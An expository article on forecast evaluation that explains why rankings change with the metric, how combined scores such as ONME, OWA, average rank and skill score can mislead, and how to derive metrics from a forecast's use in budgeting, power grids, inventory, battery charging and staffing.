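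This method ranked second of 19 on the whole-market total, measured by WAPE, and no other method was significantly better. On individual customers, measured by RMSSE, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. The change of metric is an obvious possible explanation for the difference in rank.

When Islam and Mohammed ranked the methods on the total by RMSSE instead of WAPE, the company's method moved from second to first. Using the same metric for both tests therefore slightly widened the gap between its ranks on the total and on individual customers. When they repeated both tests with the same 19 methods and the same eight starting dates, the method was still second on the total and ranked 17th on individual customers. It still ranked low, at 20th of 25, when they weighted customers by how much they spend.

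The reversal happens because the ups and downs of thousands of customers mostly cancel out when their spending is added together, leaving a smooth seasonal series that many methods can forecast. In a typical month, the market total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. When Islam and Mohammed split the customers into just five groups of more than a thousand each, the method fell to 14th of 19 by WAPE.

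The same thing happened in a comparison of seven simple methods on sales at ten Walmart stores. A method like Field Nation's came first on total sales and last on individual products in individual stores, whether ranked by RMSSE or MASE. The effect was much weaker for Australian tourism, where even the most detailed series are fairly smooth. The method again fell from first to last, but only one of the other six was significantly better.

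The published scores for individual customers also support the finding that similar metrics give similar rankings. The Spearman correlation between the MASE and RMSSE rankings of the 25 methods is about 0.90, and the company's method ranks 22nd on one and 23rd on the other. However, the neural network DeepAR ranks first on RMSSE, while TimesFM 2.5 ranks first on MASE.

Islam and Mohammed found a much larger effect when they changed what the metric measures. They gave every method a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the actual value with a stated probability, such as 95%. The interval score penalizes wide ranges and adds a further penalty when the actual value falls outside the range. The correlation between rankings on point forecasts and on intervals was 0.39, and only 0.02 for customers who buy occasionally. The method with the best point forecasts ranked 11th on intervals.

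This result may not be general. On the Walmart data, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.89. Islam and Mohammed first suspected that the rankings agreed because the seven methods tested were so similar, but the correlation was still 0.89 after they added five foundation models. They don't claim to know why the two data sets differ.

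## Combined scores and what they hide

It is hard to choose a forecasting method when metrics disagree. Mubang and Hall scored 17 models on six metrics and found it difficult to tell which model was best, so they combined the six scores into one number, the Overall Normalized Metric Error (ONME). Ng and colleagues later used ONME for their four methods.

The calculation has two steps. For each metric, divide each method's error by the sum of all the methods' errors, which gives the method's share. Then average each method's shares over the metrics:

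$$\text{ONME}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{E_{jk}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}E_{ik}}$$

Here $E_{jk}$ is the error of method $j$ on metric $k$, with $K$ metrics and $M$ methods. Ng and colleagues say to divide by the errors of the "other" models, but their worked example, like the formula, includes the method's own error.

The shares on each metric add up to 1, so the ONMEs of the $M$ methods in a comparison always average $1/M$. That is 0.25 for four methods and 0.059 for 17, so ONMEs from studies with different numbers of methods aren't comparable.

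### The help line's scores in one number

These are the scores of the four help-line forecasts on the six metrics:

| | Total error | RMSE | sMAPE | DTW | Volatility error | Skewness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0% | 20 | 68.9% | 120 | 20 | undefined |
| Late | 0% | 26.5 | 41.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damped | 25% | 11.2 | 11.8% | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Early | 0% | 31.6 | 62.5% | 140 | 0 | 0 |

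Flat has no skewness, so the evaluator has to leave out either Flat or the skewness error. With the other five metrics, the shares and their averages are:

| | Total error | RMSE | sMAPE | DTW | Volatility error | ONME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0 | 0.296 | 0.224 | 0 | 0 | 0.104 |
| Early | 0 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.467 | 0 | 0.232 |
| Damped | 1 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
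| Flat | 0 | 0.224 | 0.373 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Damped has the best RMSE and sMAPE but ranks third on ONME, almost level with Flat. Most of its ONME comes from the error in its total. It is the only forecast with the wrong total, so its share of that error is 1, the highest possible.

That share would be 1 no matter how small Damped's error was. Suppose we replace Damped with a forecast that is right in every hour except the peak, where it has 69 calls instead of 70. Its total is only 0.6% too low, but its share of the total error is still 1, and its ONME is 0.205. Late ranks better, with an ONME of 0.115, even though its rush comes an hour late.

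### One metric against five

Something similar happened in the Venezuelan Twitter data of Ng and colleagues. ARIMA beat the Hawkes process on five of the six metrics but had the worse ONME:

| | ARIMA | Hawkes |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.152 | 0.320 |
| RMSE | 0.224 | 0.266 |
| sMAPE | 0.233 | 0.268 |
| DTW | 0.204 | 0.258 |
| Volatility error | 0.255 | 0.259 |
| Skewness error | 0.397 | 0.014 |
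| **ONME** | **0.244** | **0.231** |
| ONME without skewness | 0.213 | 0.274 |

ARIMA's advantages on the first five metrics add up to 0.30, but the Hawkes process's advantage on skewness alone is 0.38. Without skewness, ARIMA moves from third of the four methods to first, and the Hawkes process drops from first to third. Skewness is a poor metric to decide the ranking, because a few extreme hours can determine its value for a whole week.

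The shifted baseline had the lowest mean ONME over the six data sets, at 0.219, followed by the average of the ARIMA and Hawkes forecasts (0.233), the Hawkes process (0.237) and ARIMA (0.311). Ng and colleagues call the shifted baseline the overall winner but note that it wasn't the best everywhere; it had the lowest ONME on three of the six data sets.

### Equal weights

ONME gives every metric the same weight, but some metrics influence the result more than others. On the Venezuelan Twitter data, the four methods' RMSE shares range from 0.224 to 0.269, while their skewness shares range from 0.014 to 0.397. Skewness therefore separates the methods about eight times as much as RMSE does. This difference results from how widely the errors happened to vary, not from a deliberate choice.

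Weighting metrics equally gives more weight to the properties that more of them measure. Mubang and Hall included both RMSE and MAE, which measure exact timing and usually rank forecasts similarly, so exact timing got a third of the weight and volume a sixth. At the help line, RMSE and sMAPE both measure exact timing. Averaging their shares first, so that volume, exact timing, approximate timing and volatility each get a quarter of the weight, raises Damped's ONME to 0.390 and Flat's to 0.341, which puts Damped last.

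Neither weighting is more neutral than the other. The help line's budget holder would put all the weight on the total, and the person who wants a simulated day would put almost none on RMSE.

Zatri, Rziki and Zine-Dine (2026), in *A Hybrid Evaluation Metric for Time Series Forecasting*, make the weight an explicit setting, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1:

$$\text{HEM} = \alpha\,\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sigma_y} + (1-\alpha)(1-r)$$

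They computed the combined score for eleven values of $\alpha$, using five models to forecast electricity use, a share price and temperature, and the rankings varied with $\alpha$. This is more transparent than a fixed weight, because readers can see where the ranking changes. However, the two terms overlap, because the squared error already includes a part that depends on the correlation $r$. For Late and Early, that part is the whole error, so no value of $\alpha$ can change their order.

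### Scores that depend on the rivals

A method's ONME also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose someone adds a fifth forecast for the help line, 10 calls in every hour. Nobody would use it, since it misses half the calls, but it changes all the denominators:

| | ONME with four forecasts | ONME with five |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.104 | 0.086 |
| Damped | 0.331 | 0.159 |
| Early | 0.232 | 0.188 |
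| Flat | 0.333 | 0.243 |
| 10 calls every hour | | 0.324 |

Damped moves ahead of Early, although neither forecast has changed. The new forecast's total is 50% too low, so Damped's share of the total error falls from 1 to a third.

The published scores of Ng and colleagues have the same weakness. On the Venezuelan Twitter data, the average of ARIMA and Hawkes scored slightly better than ARIMA alone (0.241 against 0.244). Removing the Hawkes process from the comparison puts ARIMA ahead of the average, at 0.311 against 0.316. The removal lowers the sum of the errors by 26% to 32% on five metrics but by only 1% on skewness, where the Hawkes error was tiny, so skewness, ARIMA's worst metric, has less influence on the combined score.

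Including near-copies of a method can also affect combined scores. Twelve of Mubang and Hall's 17 models are versions of their own simulator, VAM. With all twelve included, ARMA (0.0648) and the persistence baseline (0.0649) are almost tied as the best baseline. With only the best VAM version included, ARMA leads by about 1%. The VAM versions all have fairly low skewness errors, so including more of them gives more weight to skewness, on which persistence does well.

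### Dividing by a baseline: the M4 score

A fixed baseline in the denominator removes the dependence on rivals. The M4 competition compared 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 series, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) describe in *The M4 Competition*. It ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA) of sMAPE and MASE:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE of Naive2}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE of Naive2}}\right)$$

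Naive2 is a naive forecast that adjusts for the season. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) gives a worked example in which a method has a MASE of 1.63 against 1.91 for Naive2, and an sMAPE of 12.65% against 13.56%. The ratios are 0.85 and 0.93, and their average, the OWA, is 0.89, so the method is about 11% better than Naive2 on this score.

The OWA combines two metrics of exact timing, so it reflects little of the other properties. At the help line, with Late as the baseline in place of Naive2, the OWA is 0.31 for Damped, 1.00 for Late, 1.33 for Flat and 1.42 for Early. Damped has by far the best score, although it was third on ONME.

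The choice of baseline can still affect the ranking. Suppose method A misses by 10 calls a day at one help line and 40 at another, and method B misses by 20 at both. If A is the baseline, B's errors divided by A's are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% worse than A. If B is the baseline, A's errors divided by B's are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B.

Researchers still use the OWA. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) scored 22 methods on a sample of M4's monthly series and included the OWA so that readers could compare the results with the competition's. On this sample, the OWAs of the original entries differed from their published monthly values by up to 0.03, as large as the gaps between the entries, so a lead in the second decimal place means little.

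### Ranks and win rates

Another way to combine metrics with different units is to rank the forecasts on each metric and average the ranks. On the five help-line metrics, with tied forecasts sharing a rank, the averages are 1.9 for Late, 2.2 for Damped, 2.9 for Early and 3.0 for Flat. Damped's large share of the total error now has little effect on its score, because no forecast can rank below fourth on any metric.

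The win rate puts methods in the same order as the average rank. It is the chance that a method beats a random other method on a random task, with a tie counting as half a win. In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) show that the two measures are equivalent. With $M$ methods, the win rate is $(M - \text{average rank})/(M-1)$, which is 70% for Late if each metric counts as a task.

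A forecast's rank also depends on which other forecasts are in the comparison. Adding the forecast of 10 calls in every hour leaves Damped's average rank at 2.2 but moves Late's from 1.9 to 2.3, which puts Damped first. Late's rank changes because the new forecast beats it on RMSE and sMAPE.

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, found such reversals in the published accuracies of time-series classification methods on 108 data sets. Replacing one rival method, ResNet, with STSF moved DrCIF ahead of InceptionTime on average rank. It also made the difference between them statistically significant, because the usual correction for multiple tests depends on the other comparisons.

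A researcher could deliberately improve their method's mean rank by including a weakened copy of it, because the original beats the copy on nearly every data set. Near-copies included by accident can also distort mean ranks. In tests on recommender systems, *From Variability to Stability* (2024) found that adding a slightly altered copy of an existing method left most ways of combining scores stable, but not the mean rank.

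Ranks also ignore the size of the differences. As Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out, many people would accept a 90% chance of a trivial loss for a 10% chance of a major gain, but the average rank strongly favours the opposite choice. They recommend comparing methods in pairs, so that the result doesn't depend on which other methods are included. Late, for example, beats Damped on three of the five help-line metrics and loses on two.

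### The geometric mean and the skill score

To take the size of differences into account, Shchur and colleagues also report a skill score. It divides the method's error on each task by the error of a baseline, the seasonal naive forecast, and combines the ratios with a geometric mean:

$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\frac{E_r}{E_r^{\text{baseline}}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the number of tasks. A skill score of 30% means that errors are typically 30% lower than the baseline's. In a geometric mean, halving the error on one task cancels doubling it on another, so methods A and B in the earlier example tie whichever is the baseline. Changing the baseline doesn't change how two methods rank against each other, and neither does adding or removing other methods. To reduce the effect of extreme values, Shchur and colleagues restrict each ratio to between 0.01 and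 100, which in rare cases lets the choice of baseline change the ranking.

The win rate and the skill score can disagree, as they do for three of the pretrained models in the benchmark, scored on MASE:

| | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| FlowState | 70.5% | 27.8% |
| Toto-1.0 | 66.6% | 28.2% |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9% | 29.8% |

TabPFN-TS wins least often of the three but reduces errors the most. It can use information about the future, such as planned promotions, while FlowState and Toto-1.0 can't. This probably reduces its errors a lot on some tasks and leaves its results ordinary on the rest.

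Geometric means work poorly when an error is near zero. Flat, Late and Early have no error in the total, so the geometric mean of each one's five errors is 0, however large the other four are. On the Venezuelan Twitter data, ARIMA has the best average rank of the four models, but the geometric mean of its six errors is 40% higher than that of the Hawkes process, because ARIMA's skewness error is 27 times as large.

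The choice of method changes the overall result of the social-media study as well. This table applies three ways of combining scores to the same 36 results (six metrics on six data sets):

| | ONME | Average rank | Geometric mean error (shifted baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted baseline | 0.219 | 2.44 | 1.0 |
| ARIMA–Hawkes average | 0.233 | 2.35 | 1.3 |
| Hawkes | 0.237 | 2.51 | 1.2 |
| ARIMA | 0.311 | 2.69 | 1.7 |

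The shifted baseline wins on two of the three combined scores, and the ARIMA–Hawkes average wins on the third. The shifted baseline's lead on the geometric mean comes mostly from one lucky result. Its geometric mean error is about 13% lower than that of the Hawkes process, but the difference is only about 1% without its 0.64% error on the total number of Corridor posts. ARIMA comes last on all three scores, so its ranking doesn't depend on how the metrics are combined, though it does depend on the choice of these six metrics.

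### Averaging over series

Averaging even a single metric over many series can hide how a model did on individual series. In the tests of Moghadasi and Ghaderi, one of the 47 series, on Danish hydroelectric power, pushed two average MASEs into the millions. With a geometric mean of the ratios of the network's error to the baseline's, each capped at 100, that series could have raised the result by at most about 10% compared with a series on which the network matched the baseline.

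Even with less extreme data, the winner can depend on how the scores are summarised. Islam and Mohammed scored 25 methods on 11,516 combinations of customer and starting date. DeepAR had the lowest mean RMSSE, and TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest median. IMAPA, a method for irregular demand, had the best average rank. FlowState beat the company's own method most often, in 76% of cases. The top three average ranks were too close to separate statistically, so a firm would lose little by choosing any of the three.

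The choice matters more for LightGBM, a machine-learning method. It beat the company's method in about 65% of cases and had a lower mean RMSSE, but it was significantly worse when Islam and Mohammed pooled the absolute errors of all customers. Presumably it did badly on some of the largest customers, which dominate a pooled error.

A combined score also depends on whether you average or divide first. Suppose a baseline misses by 1 call on Monday and 59 on Tuesday, and a model misses by 20 on both days. The daily ratios are 20 and 0.34, and their mean is about 10, which makes the model look about ten times worse than the baseline. Dividing the model's average miss by the baseline's average miss gives 20/30, or 0.67, so the model looks a third better. *EnergyBench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts for European power markets, uses the second method so that one calm day on which the baseline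 was nearly right can't dominate the score.

*Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (2023) gives two versions of the M4 score, OWA. The standard version adds up the errors over all series before dividing by the benchmark's errors, while the series-level version divides within each series. The series-level version is useful for judging a method on a single series, but when it is averaged over many series, a calm one with a benchmark error near zero can dominate the result.

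### Why combine scores at all

Despite these faults, some decisions need a single number. A competition with prize money has to name a winner, and a company has to pick one method to run each month. Zatri and colleagues object that rankings that keep several criteria separate may leave the user unsure which model to choose.

A combined score also makes it harder to pick a flattering metric. On the Venezuelan Twitter data, each of the four methods was best on at least one metric, so an advocate of any of them could have reported a favourable score. A combined formula prevents this only if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results. Otherwise, an advocate of the ARIMA–Hawkes average, for example, could choose average rank because it favours that method. M4's organisers handled this fairly well. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, the rules specified the OWA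 for point forecasts, and the published results also showed sMAPE and MASE separately.

Knowing the formula in advance isn't enough for forecasters to know what to aim for, however. Shchur and colleagues combine results over tasks but use only one metric in each ranking, because the best forecast can differ from one metric to another. For example, the best forecast under a score that mixes squared and absolute error lies between the mean and the median, at a point that depends on the weights. In ONME, the weights depend on the rivals' errors, which a forecaster can't know in advance.

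### Keeping more than one number

The simplest alternative to a combined score is to publish the table of metrics and let readers use the columns they need. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark paper, reports two combined scores, with the geometric mean as the main result and the average rank as a second one, which at least lets readers see when the two disagree.

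Another option is to remove only the methods that are clearly worse. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The methods that no other method dominates form the non-dominated set, or Pareto front, which *Prompting with the human-touch* (2026) defines formally for models that outline bones and muscles in medical scans. This approach needs no weights, and adding a method can't change whether one existing method dominates another.

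For the help line, Late dominates Early because it matches Early on total and volatility error and has lower RMSE, sMAPE and DTW. Flat, Late and Damped are not dominated. Flat has a lower RMSE than Late and a more accurate total than Damped, so neither dominates it. ONME ranks Early second, ahead of Damped and Flat, although anyone who could use Early would do at least as well with Late.

The weakness of this rule is that it removes very few methods when there are many metrics. Across the six data sets of Ng and colleagues, it eliminates only ARIMA on the East African YouTube posts, where the ARIMA–Hawkes average was better on all six metrics. All four methods remain in the other five data sets.

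Pareto selection works better with two or three criteria that users weigh differently. *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (2026), a study of bridge inspections, compares methods on accuracy and computing time. It reports every non-dominated method and leaves the trade-off to the engineer, because any single score would need an arbitrary weight.

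The user still has to choose one method from the set. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) compared two ways of choosing from a non-dominated set of combined forecasts for retail sales. The better one, the ideal-point method, picks the candidate closest to a hypothetical forecast with the best value on every criterion. With one of the study's search algorithms, it won on 9 of 12 measures of forecast error and inventory cost. But which candidate is closest depends on how the user scales each criterion, so the user is again weighting the criteria.

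## Choosing the metric from the use of the forecast

Any combination of metrics gives them weights, and only the person who uses the forecast has a reason to prefer one set of weights to another, so it is simpler to start from the use. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness in weather forecasts. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit users get from basing decisions on the forecast. The metrics in the previous sections all measure quality.

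A high-quality forecast doesn't always have value. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps nobody. It also describes a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but not in the right spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, but it could be very useful to someone writing a public weather warning. In the help line example, Late is a similar forecast. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's summary that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions.

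### Naming the metric in advance

In the earlier example, an hour has a 40% chance of 70 calls and a 60% chance of 10. A forecaster asked only for "a forecast" could send 34 (the mean), 10 (the median) or 70 (the 80th percentile). All three are honest summaries of the same beliefs. If the evaluator picks the metric afterwards, the ranking of forecasters depends partly on who guessed the metric correctly.

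According to Gneiting, the evaluator can either publish the metric before anyone forecasts, or ask for a particular target, such as the mean or a quantile, and score the forecasts with a metric suited to that target. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, adds that the metric should reflect what a forecast error costs the business.

Some targets have no suitable metric. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure in finance that is roughly the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. No metric always gives the lowest expected score to a forecaster who reports this measure truthfully, so ranking forecasts of it by average score doesn't work.

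### Six uses

| Use | Error that costs money or misleads | Metric | Metrics that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for a period | Wrong total | Signed total error | RMSE, MAE, sMAPE |
| Balancing a power grid | Large misses | RMSE | Percentage errors |
| Ordering stock | Too little, usually more than too much | Quantile loss | RMSE, MAE |
| Charging a battery before a peak | No warning of the peak | Shift-tolerant error, or the electricity bill | RMSE, MAE |
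| Spotting unusual periods | Missed events and false alarms | Hit rate with false alarm ratio | RMSE |
| Simulating realistic activity | Wrong mixture of quiet and busy hours | Volatility and skewness errors, with a timing metric | RMSE, MAE |

The budget is the simplest case because the signed total error directly measures what matters to the budget holder. Damped scores best on RMSE, MAE and sMAPE, but it is the only forecast with the wrong total.

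Power companies buy electricity in advance according to their forecasts and settle the difference from actual use at a balancing price. A company usually adds up forecasts for several groups of customers. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is $\sqrt{e_0^2 + e_1^2}$, where $e_1$ is the error for one group and $e_0$ is the error for all the others together. If $e_0$ is 3 MW, a group with an error of 1 MW raises the total to 3.16 MW, and one with an error of 2 MW raises it to 3.61 MW. Doubling the group's error almost quadruples what it adds, so squared error follows the cost better than absolute or percentage error does.

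A four-year simulation with Finnish market prices produced the same curve. Most of the cost came from errors during a few extreme price peaks. This is another reason to avoid percentage errors, which count every hour equally. If one group's error is much larger than all the others combined, the cost grows almost in proportion to that error, and MAE is about as good.

RMSE is also limited here because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. When a cable or transformer is close to its capacity, underestimating the peak can lead to overheating, while overestimating it by the same amount does little harm.

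The metric also affects which hours look hardest to forecast. *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility* (Gani, He and colleagues, 2026) forecasts half-hourly electricity prices in the five regions of Australia's national market. Absolute errors were largest during the steep evening price changes, and relative errors were largest at midday, when prices often fell below zero. A trader who used relative error to decide which hours to improve would work on midday, when a 50% miss usually involves much less money than in the evening.

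### Stock: a metric derived from two costs

A shop that orders too much has leftovers, and a shop that orders too little loses sales. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write the cost of ordering $Q$ when demand turns out to be $D$ as

$$C = h\max(Q - D, 0) + b\max(D - Q, 0)$$

Here $h$ is the cost of each unit left over and $b$ is the cost of each unit short.

The best order follows from asking whether to add one more unit. The extra unit saves $b$ if demand is above $Q$, and costs $h$ if it isn't. Adding units therefore pays as long as $b \cdot P(D > Q)$ is greater than $h \cdot P(D \le Q)$, and it stops paying when

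$$P(D \le Q) = \frac{b}{b + h}$$

If a missing loaf costs a bakery 3 euros and an unsold one costs 1 euro, the bakery should order enough loaves to have a 75% chance of meeting all demand. That amount is the 75% quantile of demand. The median is the 50% quantile.

The metric for a quantile $\tau$ is the quantile loss:

$$\text{QL}_\tau(f, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - f) & \text{if } y \ge f \\ (1-\tau)\,(f - y) & \text{if } y < f \end{cases}$$

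With $\tau = b/(b+h)$, the cost $C$ of ordering the forecast amount is exactly $b + h$ times the quantile loss. When $b = h$, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, so MAE is the right metric only when a unit short costs as much as a unit left over.

Suppose demand for loaves will be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, all equally likely:

| Forecast and order | Expected cost | Expected MAE | Expected RMSE |
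|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (mean and median) | 24 euros | 12 | 14.1 |
| 40 (75% quantile) | 18 euros | 14 | 17.3 |
| 50 | 20 euros | 20 | 24.5 |

If the bakery chooses its forecast by MAE or RMSE, it orders 30 loaves, which costs a third more than ordering 40. Ordering 50 also costs less than ordering 30, even though a forecast of 50 has by far the worst MAE and RMSE.

Real stock systems also have other costs. For example, fluctuating orders are expensive for suppliers, so *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) adds a charge proportional to the variance of the orders. A user who pays that cost has a good reason to prefer a smooth forecast.

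### Charging a battery

Some households and firms pay for their highest hourly load as well as for the energy they use. A battery can lower that peak if it is charged beforehand. A flat forecast doesn't show when to charge it, but can still get a lower error than a forecast with the right peak half an hour late. This is because of the double penalty, which counts the late peak as an error both when it occurs and when it was forecast. The adjusted error of Haben and colleagues avoids this by allowing small shifts in timing.

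An evaluator can also calculate the bill directly instead of using a proxy. Houben, Ajanovic and colleagues (2024) do this with a simulated battery in *Net Load Error*. At each step, a controller uses the current forecast to plan the charging that would give the lowest peak. It carries out only the first action in the plan, updates the battery's charge level, and plans again with the next forecast. The evaluator then multiplies each day's highest load by the tariff's peak charge and adds up the results to get the bill. A second run uses the actual load as the forecast. The difference between the two bills is the net load error.

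Houben and colleagues tried this on six machine-learning models of the load in Los Angeles County, but their short paper includes no scores, so it doesn't show how much the ranking differs from that by RMSE. The method is convincing as a definition of value for that battery, but it may rank the models differently for another battery or tariff. *Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting* found that the best shift limit depended on what the battery was for, and concludes that evaluators should judge household forecasts by their application.

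A cruder metric may be enough. In a simulation of 500 Finnish homes with batteries, most of the savings came from lowering each month's peak. The error in the monthly peaks, calculated from 12 hours a year, predicted the savings almost as well as the usual metrics calculated from all 8,760 hours.

### Unusual periods

Some people who look for unusual periods want a forecast of normal activity, so that they can investigate any hour that is far from it. Suppose an hour usually has 10 calls, but on 1 day in 20 a fault raises the number to 210. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the mean, 20, which is wrong on every normal day. The forecast that minimizes MAE is the median, 10, so MAE is the better metric for this use. A shift-tolerant metric would be a mistake, because a rush at a strange hour is one of the things these users want to notice.

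Other users want a warning in advance, which makes the forecast a yes or a no. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research explains the scores with an invented year of rain forecasts. The forecasts predicted rain on 82 of the 105 rainy days, a hit rate of 78%. They predicted rain on 120 days in total, and 38 of those stayed dry, a false alarm ratio of 32%. The hit rate needs to be read with the false alarm ratio because forecasting rain every day would give a hit rate of 100%.

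Suppose the event at the help line is an hour with more than 50 calls. If the evaluator counts by the hour, Late has one miss and one false alarm, while Flat and Damped each have one miss and no false alarms. If the evaluator counts by the day, Late and Early each have a hit, and Flat and Damped still miss the event. The length of the period changes the result, as it did with the total error.

### Simulated activity

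The person who wants a realistic day should use volatility error and skewness error, since RMSE would lead them to choose Damped. Both errors ignore the order of the hours, so this person also needs a metric that depends on it. They can use DTW, or compare autocorrelation if the clock time doesn't matter.

### The manager's four forecasts

The manager's case shows how a decision can replace a metric entirely. Suppose the manager staffs each hour for the number of calls in the forecast, and keeps the staff for the peak on duty for an hour before and an hour after it. Flat has no peak, so it gives staff for 20 calls all day. These are the results on the actual day, with the cost in units of one idle slot (the staff time for one call):

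| | Unanswered calls | Idle slots | Cost if an unanswered call costs 1 | Cost if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Late | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Damped | 30 | 40 | 70 | 130 |
| Early | 80 | 120 | 200 | 360 |

With Late, staff answer every call, but enough staff for 70 calls are kept on for three hours when they are needed for only one. With Damped, staff miss 30 calls but have less idle time. Late is the better forecast if an unanswered call costs more than twice as much as an idle slot, and Damped is better if it costs less. The manager therefore doesn't need to know the exact cost of an unanswered call to choose between them. MAE and RMSE favour Damped and DTW favours Late, whatever the costs are.

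### Whether accuracy pays

Most research on how often the choice of metric matters in practice is about inventory. Marik and colleagues forecast daily food sales for Walmart stores in California, using data from the M5 competition. They ordered exactly the forecast amount each day and charged 1 for each unit left over and 2, 5 or 10 for each unit short. Of seven models, an LSTM, a kind of neural network, had the best RMSE and MAE, and it was also the cheapest when each unit short cost 2. When each unit short cost 5 or 10, another neural network, the Temporal CNN, was cheaper.

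Based on the published costs, the LSTM's average error of 1.24 units consisted of about 0.63 left over and 0.62 short. The Temporal CNN's error was larger, at 1.29, but only 0.60 of it was short, so it becomes cheaper once a missing unit costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a leftover one. The cost differences are small, under 2%, and the more accurate models were generally cheaper.

However, if a shortage costs five times as much as a leftover, the best order is the 83% quantile of demand, but Marik and colleagues ordered the point forecast. Even the Temporal CNN met only 63% of demand, so the comparison partly favors whichever model happens to forecast high.

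In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (2025), Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos ran simulations on the M5 data with quantile forecasts and counted the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, the best method was sometimes not the most accurate, especially for products that sell rarely and for short delivery times. In an earlier study on the same data, *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* (2023), Theodorou and Spiliotis found that better accuracy generally lowers costs, but that improving the ordering rule can save even more.

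The largest divergence comes from spare parts. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, tested 38 forecasting methods for a logistics firm whose parts have no demand in 70% of months. They replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every part in it was in stock. The Spearman correlation between the methods' ranks on accuracy and on filled orders was −0.555, so the more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. Two of the methods show the pattern:

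| | Rank on accuracy | Orders filled | Stock held (naive forecast = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Croston's method | 35 | 86% | 1.42 |

Croston's method estimates the size of orders and the gaps between them separately. It tends to forecast too much in months without demand, which lowers its measured accuracy but leaves more parts in stock when an order comes.

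The result is less surprising than the negative correlation suggests, because Croston's method filled more orders by using more stock. An operator who ignored the cost of stock could fill every order by buying enormous quantities. Chin and colleagues show this trade-off within a single model, TimesFM, on a sample of 500 parts. Multiplying its forecasts by 0.75 gave the best accuracy but reduced the share of demand periods fully served from 64% to 59%. Doubling the forecasts raised that share to 72% but required about three times as much stock.

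All 38 methods also used the same safety factor, which sets how much extra stock to hold against uncertainty. When each method used the factor that minimised its own cost, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. On monthly M5 data, where sales are more regular, the correlation was positive, at 0.36.

*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) compares methods for spare parts by total inventory cost, which is a fairer test than the share of orders filled. RMSE and MAE were still only weakly related to that cost. The most accurate methods, XGBoost and random forests, didn't always have the lowest cost, and Croston's method and its relatives could cost much less. Together these studies suggest that accuracy is a reasonable guide for products that sell steadily but a poor one for products that sell rarely. *Judging the judges through accuracy-implication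 metrics* recommends measuring both accuracy and the effects on stock whenever a forecast is used to manage stock.

### Errors that don't affect the choice

A lower error can also lead to worse choices between options. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, treated the test scores of 19 language models on 12 data sets with dated questions as time series. They forecast each model's score for the next period from its past scores, then chose the model with the highest forecast.

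At monthly resolution, persistence (repeating last month's score) had an MAE of 0.0174, which was 19.8% lower than the 0.0216 for the average of all past months. But choosing by persistence picked the best model less often than choosing by the average, and more often picked a model over two percentage points worse than the best.

Thomas and colleagues explain this by splitting each forecast error into the average error over all 19 models in that month and the remainder for each model. If a month's questions are unusually hard, every model's score falls, and a forecast that misses this is too high for all of them. That shared error raises the MAE but can't change which model has the highest forecast. After they removed the shared error, persistence's advantage over the average fell from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2, a forecasting model, kept an advantage of 23.3%, and it did choose better than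 the average.

The explanation accounts for most of the lost advantage, but not for why persistence chose worse. A likely reason is that one month's score is noisy, and a little noise can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models. Either way, anyone who uses forecasts to choose between options should subtract the shared error first or, more simply, score the choices. The same applies to forecasting which topics will become popular.

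### One forecast for many users

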